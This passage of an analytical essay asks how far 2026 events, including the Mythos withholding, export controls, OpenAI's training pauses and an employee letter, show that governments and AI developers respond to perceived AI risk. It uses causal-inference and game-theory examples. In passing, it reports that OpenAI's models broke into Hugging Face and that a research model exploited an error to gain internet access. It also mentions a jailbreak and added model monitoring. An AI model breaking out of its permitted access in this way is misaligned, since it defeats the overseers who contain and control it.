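Conley and Taber use Georgia's HOPE scholarship, which began paying tuition for qualifying students in 1993, to illustrate the problem. College enrollment in Georgia rose by an estimated 7.8 percentage points relative to 40 states and the District of Columbia, which had no such program. A standard method put the 95% confidence interval at 5.8 to 9.7 points. Conley and Taber instead used the ordinary fluctuations in those other places to judge how large W could be. Their interval ran from −1 to 21 points, so the data could not rule out that the scholarship had no effect. When they used ten states that had introduced similar scholarships, the estimate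 was 5.1 points and the interval was 1.2 to 9.3, which excludes zero.

They also ran simulations with a real effect built in. Their test detected it 14% of the time when one group changed its policy, 30% with two, 54% with five and 83% with ten. A common alternative method detected the effect far more often with one changed group, but it also rejected a true hypothesis 84% of the time instead of the intended 5%. An estimate from a single policy change may therefore look precise only because it was produced with the wrong method.

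ChatGPT is a harder case than the Georgia scholarship because it reached every place at once, leaving none untouched for comparison.

An observer could instead rank the rise in AI bills against the rise in bills on 41 other topics, such as gene editing or cryptocurrency. This would account for the congressional calendar, which affects every topic, and the p-value could fall to 1/42, or about 0.024. But topics compete for legislators' time, and Axios reported that some prominent AI legislators saw AI rules as the next step in their earlier work on privacy, so ChatGPT would have affected these comparisons too. Even a clear result would show only that AI bills rose unusually fast, not which feature of ChatGPT was responsible or what a shock twice as large would have done.

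### Do the 2026 shocks supply more doses?

The announcement of Mythos in April 2026 and the Hugging Face breach in July provide evidence that ChatGPT could not. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, so ease of use can't explain the reaction to it. The federal order that followed within two months is evidence that reports of danger can lead a government to act even when most people can't try the product. Novelty and media coverage were still among the possible causes.

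A second shock also lowers the smallest possible p-value. There are 28 ways to choose two half-years out of eight, so if the two with shocks also had the two largest responses, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1/28, or about 0.036. That is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the calculation still assumes that the half-years were otherwise alike, and a different administration was in power by 2026. Counting the breach as a third shock would lower the figure to 1/56, but officials were still dealing with Mythos when it happened.

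That overlap also makes it hard to draw a curve. Pharmacologists who give a patient several doses usually wait for each to wear off before giving the next. By 2026, officials had already been through one alarm and had built testing institutes because of it, so the same news might have affected them differently than in 2022. The sizes of the doses are also unknown. The survey by Hatz and colleagues might have provided a common scale, but it has waves only from 2022 and 2023. It is also unclear whether a voluntary testing framework combined with export controls on one company's models is a larger response than President Biden's requirement to share test results.

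All four shapes therefore remain possible. The 2026 response may have been proportional to a greater alarm, or worry may have fallen below a threshold in 2025 and then risen above it again. The response may have been no stronger than in 2023, as leveling off would predict, or it may have been a second burst. The fading burst is the easiest to test because it predicts that, without a new shock, federal controls should loosen during 2027 even if officials consider the models just as dangerous. Repeating the survey questions while tracking those controls would help show whether worry had faded or only the response.

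## Can the effect of risk be separated from the effect of who governs?

The US federal response to AI risk weakened in 2025, and the new president is the obvious explanation. Loesel notes that Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, and the Center for American Progress adds that Trump had campaigned on repealing it. Public attention and AI capabilities can't have changed much in those hours, so the timing is good evidence that the change of president caused this particular decision.

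The timing is much weaker evidence about the rest of 2025. AI models became more capable during the year, which should have raised perceived risk. ChatGPT was no longer new. Competition with China also became more prominent. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivaled leading American ones, on the day of Trump's inauguration. Another president might have relaxed the rules under the same conditions. The explanations overlap even for the repeal, because one of Trump's objections to Biden's requirement was that it could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. We can't observe whether he would have kept the requirement if China had been ten years behind.

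### Two models that fit the same three periods

A forecast can depend heavily on which explanation is right, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose that perceived risk, S, was 1 before ChatGPT, 3 after its launch and 4 under the new president, while the response, R, was 1, then 5, then 2. P is 1 under the new president and 0 before, so a 1 stands for a reluctant government, the reverse of the earlier formula. N is 1 when AI is a novelty that dominates the news, and 0 otherwise.

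In Model A, politics explains the fall in the third period:

R = −1 + 2S − 5P

In Model B, fading novelty explains it:

R = 2/3 + S/3 + (10/3)N

| Period | S | P | N | Actual R | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the launch | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New president | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Far more dangerous AI | 10 | 1 | 0 | Unknown | 14 | 4 |

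Both models fit the data exactly. In the third period, for example, Model A gives −1 + 8 − 5 = 2 and Model B gives 2/3 + 4/3 = 2. But if perceived risk rises to 10 under the same president, with no novelty, Model A predicts a response of 14 and Model B predicts 4.

Model A is more optimistic than Model B. If the president held back a strong response in 2025, the underlying reaction to danger must be strong, at two points of response for every point of perceived risk. In Model B the reaction to danger was always weak, and most of the activity in 2023 was excitement about a new product. People who blame Trump for the retreat of 2025 therefore have some reason to expect a strong response later, even from Trump.

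More data may not settle the matter, even if the response recovers while the same president is in office. Suppose that in a fourth period perceived risk reaches 6, the president is the same, and a striking new AI system makes the technology a novelty again. Model A predicts a response of −1 + 12 − 5 = 6, and Model B predicts 2/3 + 2 + 10/3 = 6. A response of 6 would be a large reversal, but it would not favor either model.

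This isn't a fluke of arithmetic. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

A − B = (5/3)(S − 1 − 3P − 2N)

so the models agree whenever S equals 1 + 3P + 2N, and all four periods meet that condition. Any blend of the two also fits all four. An equal blend predicts a response of 9 when perceived risk is 10.

A different fourth period could separate them. If perceived risk were 6 without any novelty, Model A would still predict 6, but Model B would predict only about 2.7. A novel period with perceived risk of 7 instead of 6 would also work in principle, since Model A would predict 8 and Model B about 6.3. But an observer would then have to measure perceived risk to within a single point, and nobody has a scale that precise for AI.

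### The federal reversal of 2026

The real fourth period began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Trump was still president, and within three months the federal government was deciding who could use the most capable American models.

The order of 2 June was the first step. Apart from the voluntary 30-day access already described, much of the order published by the White House concerns the government's own computer security. It gives agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects secret government networks, then decides which models are capable enough for the framework to cover. That decision does not depend on other dangers, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

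The export controls came ten days later, in a government letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company had seen the technique used to find a few minor, known flaws, and said that other public models could find them too. According to Transformer, an official told Axios that the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks.

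The government turned to OpenAI on 25 June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. The next day OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) adds that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer. The company agreed to this as a short-term step but objected to making it the long-term default.

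Neither restriction lasted three weeks. The government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then dropped the controls on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department based that decision on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means a product reaches people who should not have it. Anthropic said it would give federal testers access to future models before release and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

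GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". Anyone scoring the response has to decide which account to believe.

Trump's public statements in the fall were not consistent either. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed. The next day, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen, but granted that some regulation was needed (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). A day later, he wrote that the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that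 the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", days after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists public interest groups and religious organizations among those the force will consult. The force's stated aim is to keep America in the lead, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). After the midterms, Trump told an interviewer "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

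Then, on 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed strong rules. Reports differ on his wording. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House pool reports, says he rejected any form of "robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the phrase as "globalist regulation". Opposing "robust regulation" rules out strict laws at home, while opposing "globalist regulation" may rule out only international ones, so a researcher coding presidential statements would score the two versions differently.

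### Why did the government change course?

The reversal refutes the simple theory that federal restraint depends only on who is president. It is much harder to establish how much of the change was due to perceived risk.

Fear of cyberattacks would explain the June measures well. The order selects models by their cyber capabilities, the official quoted by Axios wanted time to strengthen defenses, and the government lifted both restrictions after further testing or review. But security interests could have produced much the same policy. An intelligence agency might want early access to a powerful hacking tool because others could do harm with it, because the agency wants to use it, or both. Under the order, the government also helps to select the partners who get early access. Even if fear was the main motive, it was fear of a familiar kind of harm, so the measures are not evidence of how the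 same officials would react to signs that a model might escape human control.

The dispute with Anthropic can explain only some of the events. In February the Defense Department had declared the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop limits on the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Brennan Center notes that a federal judge found this designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. But hostility to Anthropic alone would not explain why officials restricted OpenAI two weeks later.

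But the government treated the two companies differently. Anthropic got a legal order after its launch and lost every user of two models, whereas OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept some customers. The dispute might explain the difference, but so might the companies' reactions. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. OpenAI may have agreed so readily because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, as the Center for American Progress argues. With only two companies, which differed in several ways at once, it is impossible to tell how much each difference mattered.

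The midterms are a less convincing explanation for June. Superville and Tang describe AI as a major election-year issue, but the complaints they mention are about farmland, water and electricity bills, and Trump kept supporting data centers despite them. He was also most dismissive of guardrails in September, seven weeks before the vote, when he should have had a strong wish to please worried voters. The election better explains November. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, so Trump would need their votes to pass any AI legislation, whether or not AI had become more frightening.

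Competition with China is the rival explanation that has been used to account for almost everything. A president who believes that "whoever wins AI wins" has a reason to repeal safety rules, but the same motive should also have worked against the June restrictions. Stratfor warned that they threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory. The administration imposed them anyway, which suggests that some other concern outweighed the race, at least for a few weeks. But the desire to stay ahead can also produce restrictions. Days before the Shenzhen speech, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), the US moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. A simple count of restrictive AI measures would include this one, although it restricts a competitor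 and not American developers.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* denies that there was a reversal. It argues that the June order continued the administration's usual way of governing, which relies on executive discretion, deals with favored companies and control over access to valuable things. On this view, the government of 2025 was willing to control AI companies but reluctant to bind itself with rules. If that is correct, a variable that labels the administration "reluctant" is inaccurate, and the events of 2026 were surprising partly because of that label.

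Given these explanations, I still think perceived cyber risk played a substantial part in June, since the race with China favored the opposite response and the dispute with Anthropic can't explain the treatment of OpenAI. But Mythos was new as well as alarming, which makes 2026 similar to the fourth period of the example. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos, but no one can observe how a different president would have responded in 2026. In Model A, a willing government facing a perceived risk of 6 would have responded with 11 instead of 6, while in Model B the choice of president would have made no difference.

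### How a study of mass shootings separated the two

Researchers can separate the effect of an alarming event from the effect of the party in power if such events happen in many places, at unpredictable times, and under each party. Mass shootings in the United States meet these conditions. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, used them to study gun laws in all 50 states from 1990 to 2014. They counted shootings that killed at least four people besides the shooter, with at least three victims from outside the shooter's family, and excluded gang and drug crime. Their data cover 169 shootings, 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 new laws.

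The researchers used difference in differences, with all other states as the comparison. They allowed each state its own usual level and trend, and each year its own national baseline, so anything that affected all states equally in a given year, including who was president, cancelled out. They also accounted for the two-year legislative cycle, which complicates the counts of AI bills.

States introduced 15% more firearm bills in the year after a mass shooting, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. The laws they passed depended on which party was in power.

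| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Firearm bills introduced | +48% | +11% (not significant) |
| Firearm laws enacted | +32% | +7% (not significant) |
| Laws that loosen gun rules | +115% | Decrease (not significant) |

Overall, mass shootings had no significant effect on laws that tighten gun rules, though these estimates were imprecise. Both parties did tighten the law after shootings that killed ten or more people, but this finding is based on only 11 cases.

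Several checks support the causal interpretation. Of 32 economic, demographic and policy variables, only unemployment was significantly associated with where and when shootings occurred, and the main analysis controlled for it. The researchers randomly assigned imaginary shootings to states and years without real ones, 1,000 times over, and found no sign that their method produced spurious effects. Removing any single state made little difference to the results. The weakest part of the data is the classification of laws. Two people read a summary of each law without knowing the state, the year or the purpose of the study, and agreed on a category only 52% of the time. The analysis of tightening and loosening therefore uses only 37% of the laws.

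For AI, the most important lesson is that the same kind of alarm can push two governments in different directions. The formula R = a + bS + cP doesn't allow this, because perceived risk has the same slope, b, under every government. A formula that does allow it needs another term:

R = a + bS + cP + dSP

The slope is now b when P is 0 and b + d when P is 1, so it can be negative in one case and positive in the other. Republican legislators often argued that armed citizens could stop a shooter, so for them a shooting was a reason to loosen the law. Trump made a comparable argument in September 2026, saying that winning the AI race would help to address the risks of AI. If a government believes that, rising fear could speed up development. To estimate d, we need at least four kinds of period, with low and high perceived risk under each type of government. Even then, we have to assume that nothing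 else changes.

The gun study's estimates suggest that one death in a mass shooting influences the number of bills as much as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, so legislators were not responding to the number of deaths alone. Each hour of television news about guns after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. But deadlier shootings also got more coverage, and Luca and colleagues could not separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the number of deaths. This is the same difficulty as separating perceived risk from novelty in Models A and B, and it remained even with 25 years of data from 50 states.

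An alarming event can also change who governs. Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that mass shootings lowered the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they occurred, and got similar results by comparing successful shootings with failed ones. If fear of AI ever decides an election, part of the effect of risk will come through the change of government, and an analysis that holds the government constant would leave that part out.

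### Could states or countries supply an AI panel?

A panel (data that follow many places over several years) of fifty states over four years would provide 200 observations of AI policy, compared with 1,250 in the gun study. A bigger problem than the small number is that the main AI shocks were national. ChatGPT and Mythos reached every state at once, so a model that gave each year its own baseline would count their entire effect as part of that baseline.

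Comparing states could still show how politics changes the response to a shared shock. Suppose that after a shock, AI bills rise from 4 to 10 in the average Democratic state and from 4 to 7 in the average Republican one. The 3 extra bills in the Democratic state are an estimate of how much more Democratic states respond, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The rise of 3 bills that both groups share might be due to the shock or to anything else that happened that year. The comparison therefore gives information about d in the extended formula, but not about b.

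To estimate b, researchers would need AI events that strike some states and not others. Data centers vary from place to place, but companies choose where to build them, and a town that objects to a data center's water use isn't reacting to dangerous AI. Crashes of self-driving cars or deepfake scandals in schools come closer to chance events. Researchers could classify each law passed afterward as tightening or loosening the rules, as in the gun study. But this would show how legislatures respond to small, local harms, which may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a model that could disable a power grid.

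States are also less independent in AI policy than in gun policy. Federal gun law sets a minimum that states add to, whereas federal AI law may set a maximum. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. A legislature that expects this may not act, however worried its members are. California's law applies to companies whose models people use in all 50 states, so other legislatures may also feel less need for their own. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect of shootings on neighboring states' gun laws, but that result may not hold for AI.

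Politics vary more across countries, because elections fall at different times. Comparing countries already provides a rough check on the theory that Trump alone explains the retreat of 2025. The European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act that year, although Ursula von der Leyen had led it since 2019. In the UK, a Labour government that had been in office since July 2024 renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. These changes suggest that something besides the US presidency contributed to the retreat, perhaps competition or fading novelty. But the evidence is weak, because the delayed European rules had little to do with catastrophe, renaming an institute does not necessarily change policy, and both the Commission and the UK government had reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

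A panel of countries is also limited because one government's response can affect the data for all the others. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos, users everywhere lost access. In addition, few countries have a frontier developer to restrain. Most governments can regulate how people use AI, but there are hardly any observations outside the United States and China of a government deciding whether to hold back one of the most capable models.

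Findings from even a good panel can go out of date. Poliquin, writing after the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, noted that the gun control movement had become richer and better organized since 2014, and that several states had tightened their laws after the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida. Legislatures may therefore have begun to respond differently to shootings soon after the data ended.

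## How much can the behavior of a few developers show?

The United States has one federal government at a time, but several companies train frontier models, and each can decide how fast to develop them. These companies might therefore provide the independent observations that governments don't.

The formula for grouped events applies here too, with all the firms in one group. If n firms respond to a danger, and r is the correlation between any two firms' responses, the effective number of independent observations is

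n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the responses of n firms have correlation r with one another, the effective number of independent responses is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). With five firms and r = 0.7 (an illustrative figure), this is 5/3.8, or about 1.3. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each firm's response has variance v, the average of n independent responses has variance v/n, while the average of correlated responses has the larger variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because errors that the firms share don't cancel out. Adding firms hardly helps, because the effective number approaches 1/r as n grows. A hundred firms would count as only about 1.4.

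Nobody has measured r for AI developers, but there are good reasons to think it is high. Developers compete for the same staff, which leads them to copy one another. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

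Developers also react to each other directly. Amodei published his call for a slowdown at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, replied in agreement an hour later, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

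Sometimes the government coordinates developers' decisions. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe a White House accord of 29 September that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. All six later accepted the same voluntary deadlines, including 31 December for hiring an outside safety auditor (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). For that decision r is close to 1, so the six firms should be counted as one observation.

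A high correlation does make firms easier to compare, because shared errors cancel when one response is subtracted from another. If each response has variance v and the correlation is r, the difference between two firms has variance 2v(1 − r), which is 0.6v when r is 0.7 and 2v when the responses are independent. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some work, while Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both had seen the same news, so they probably responded differently because of something specific to each company. But they differed in their models, safeguards and recent accidents, and we can't tell from one pair which difference mattered.

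### What more than 1,100 employees asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that work.

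The signers did not ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that they didn't want one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their reasons for signing also varied. Danny Sawyer, a Google employee cited in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

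The signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A launch-day copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later. The signers' judgments are not independent, and even if the correlation between them were only 0.1, 1,200 signatures would be equivalent to about 10 independent judgments.

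The statement is strong evidence that many people who build these systems were worried, or at least wanted others to prepare. It is weak evidence of a response, because signing did not oblige any company to give anything up. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Individual signers may have risked more than their employers did. The launch-day list includes 267 anonymous signers, some of whom may have feared consequences at work.

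### What the companies gave up

In 2026, developers also took steps that lost them time, money or customers. Some affected pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, and others affected reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for succeeding at tasks.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic withholds Mythos from the public | The model can find and exploit hidden security flaws | Access for selected partners |
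| Announced 18 August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring | Other research and product work |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI keeps its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | To test safeguards and gather evidence that models behave as intended | Smaller training runs |
| September | OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model exploited an error to get limited internet access | Training resumes on 1 October |
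| Announced 30 November | Anthropic delays a pretraining run by six weeks | To give safety work time to keep up | Other research and development |

The August pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any AI development over safety, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for the pause: the Hugging Face breach, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI also reported great cost and delays to its research. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

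OpenAI's pause is better evidence than a signature, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fear. OpenAI had already promised to pause development if a model reached the critical level, so it may have paused to keep that promise. The promise reflected a common view. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI was also rewriting the policy when it announced the pause, and it could loosen its commitments in the process. A pause can also benefit the company. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without one.

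The pause was also short. OpenAI announced it less than three weeks before releasing Astra in early September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports the later halt, after which the company barred internet access during frontier training.

The length of a delay is a poor measure of its effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next ones. Lifland estimates that this shorter wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up while progress accelerated.

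Staged releases are even harder to interpret. A company that gives a model to selected partners first temporarily sacrifices revenue from everyone else. But it may do so because it is short of computing power or under government pressure, as OpenAI was with GPT-5.6. Mythos is easier to interpret because Anthropic withheld it before the federal government had a framework for early access. Even so, announcing that the model was too dangerous to release also advertised Anthropic's technology.

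### Why a worried company may keep racing

A company that wants to slow down may still not do so alone. Suppose it values the extra safety from slowing at 5 points. If it slows while its rivals race, it loses 8 points' worth of customers, staff and influence, for a net of −3. G is what it gains by racing while its rivals slow.

| | Rivals slow | Rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 5 | −3 |
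| Company races | G | 0 |

If its rivals race, the company races too, because racing then yields 0 and slowing yields −3. What it does if they slow depends on G. If G is 2, it slows with them, so companies need only a credible assurance that the others will slow. If G is 7, it races anyway, so somebody has to enforce the slowdown. This second case is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios uses for the labs' situation. Companies may all race in either case, so an observer who sees them racing can't tell whether G is 2 or 7.

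The observer also can't tell how worried the companies are. In this example, a company slows alone only if it values the extra safety at more than 8. Companies that value it at 0 and at 7 behave identically, so a response function estimated from their behavior would be flat across that range. It could rise abruptly if a law or treaty removed the competitive pressure. Behavior can therefore understate concern by a wide margin. This is reassuring only to a forecaster who expects something to remove the pressure, because concern doesn't make anyone safer unless it changes behavior.

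Competitive pressure makes it harder for AI developers to slow down, but not impossible. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but face competition, the prospect of huge stock offerings and a White House that wants to stay ahead of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's pauses show that one company can stop some work for a few weeks without waiting for the others. They are much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year, when it would fall much further behind its rivals.

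### Would an unworried company say the same things?

Critics argue the opposite, that public statements exaggerate the companies' concern. Berkowitz suggests that the industry may only be able to avoid a crackdown on terms it doesn't control by putting safety first in public. The September endorsements came about seven weeks before the midterms, when legislators were pressing for action. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leader could gain from a slowdown that preserved its lead. The New York legislator Alex Bores argued that tech companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits.

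In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) writes that he signed the statement because he agreed with it, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His resignation is stronger evidence of sincerity than a signature because he gave up a job. But even if employees are sincere, their company may endorse the same statement for commercial reasons.

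David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, proposed a test. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid to shape regulation in their favor or an election-season trick. The test is informative only if a company passes it. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a company is truly worried, and makes these illustrative assumptions:

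| Evidence | Probability if worried | Probability if not worried | Updated chance that it is worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a statement | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Makes a costly pause alone | 0.3 | 0.05 | 86% |
| Makes no such pause | 0.7 | 0.95 | 42% |

An endorsement barely changes the odds, and neither does the absence of a pause, because competition would stop most worried companies from pausing alone.

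Better evidence would come from situations, such as lobbying, in which a worried company and an unworried one have reason to behave differently. A company that is worried but trapped should welcome rules that bind both it and its rivals. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants federal safety rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and that he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. But a leading company may find rules easier to meet than its rivals do, so its support would be more convincing if the rule would hurt it more than them.

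A second test is what a company does when a rival slows down and competitive pressure eases. Anthropic did not pause in August, although OpenAI had already said it was pausing part of its work. A company unworried about the risks would have kept going, but so would one that trusted its own safeguards or expected OpenAI to resume within weeks.

Private behavior may be the most revealing, because a delay that nobody hears about can't improve a company's reputation. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. If these evaluators can see training records and internal decisions, they could check whether companies also hold back in private.

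### One company more or fewer

With so few developers, including or excluding one can change an estimate considerably. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are a simple example. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a count of them for three companies, with employee numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Companies included | Signers | Employees | Share who signed |
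|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |
| Without Anthropic | 549 | 20,692 | 2.7% |
| Without OpenAI | 745 | 15,786 | 4.7% |
| Without Google DeepMind | 896 | 16,040 | 5.6% |

The estimate ranges from 2.7% to 5.6% depending on which company is left out. The record of costly acts is even more sensitive to leaving out one company. Without OpenAI, the table would contain no halt to training before Anthropic announced its delay at the end of November.

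A company's arrival or departure can also change what the others do. In the earlier game, suppose that G is 2 and all the companies have agreed to slow. A new competitor then reaches the frontier and races. Slowing is now worth −3 to each of the others, so they all race, and the measured response falls to zero even though none of them has become less worried. If the newcomer were far enough behind that they lost only 4 points instead of 8, slowing would still be worth 1 and the agreement would hold.

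SpaceX looked like a possible holdout of this kind in July, when Mowshowitz found its AI staff conspicuously missing from the signers. Musk's endorsement in September made an American slowdown look more feasible, but Berkowitz saw no similar change in attitude in China. Amodei's proposal allows for this by limiting any slowdown among democracies to the length of the American lead. If US companies then sped up again because Chinese models were catching up, an observer might wrongly conclude that the companies had stopped worrying.

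## What does the lack of an AI disaster leave unknown?

The government and company responses described so far all came without an AI disaster. Four years without one provide a little evidence about how often AI disasters happen, but no direct evidence about how strongly society would respond to one, so both remain uncertain.

### Zero disasters in four years

Suppose that disasters strike independently at a constant rate of λ per year. The probability of seeing none in four years is then e<sup>−4λ</sup>. The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

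e<sup>−4λ</sup> = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/4 ≈ 0.75

Four years without an AI disaster are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any constant rate up to about 0.75 a year, or one disaster every 16 months. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster in the next year would be 53%. The 0.75 figure is only an upper limit, and a forecaster may have good reasons to think the true rate is far lower, but those reasons have to come from evidence other than the count. Lowering the limit to 0.01 a year would take about 300 years without a disaster.

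The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because AI systems are becoming more capable and more people are using them. If the rate doubled every year, four years without a disaster would be compatible with a rate of 0.2 disasters a year in the first year, 1.6 in the fourth and 3.2 in the fifth.

### Zero trials of the response

There has been no AI disaster, so no one has been able to observe whether a government would respond strongly to one, for example by passing binding limits on AI training within a year. A forecaster's estimate of the probability of a strong response is still whatever they believed before seeing any data.

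A forecaster might start with a uniform prior on p, the probability that the government responds strongly to a disaster, treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The mean is 1/2, and the 95% interval runs from 0.025 to 0.975. If a disaster then happened and the government responded strongly, updating by Bayes' rule would change the probability density from 1 to 2p and raise the mean to 2/3. The probability that p is below x would be x², so the 95% interval would run from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 0.16 to 0.99.

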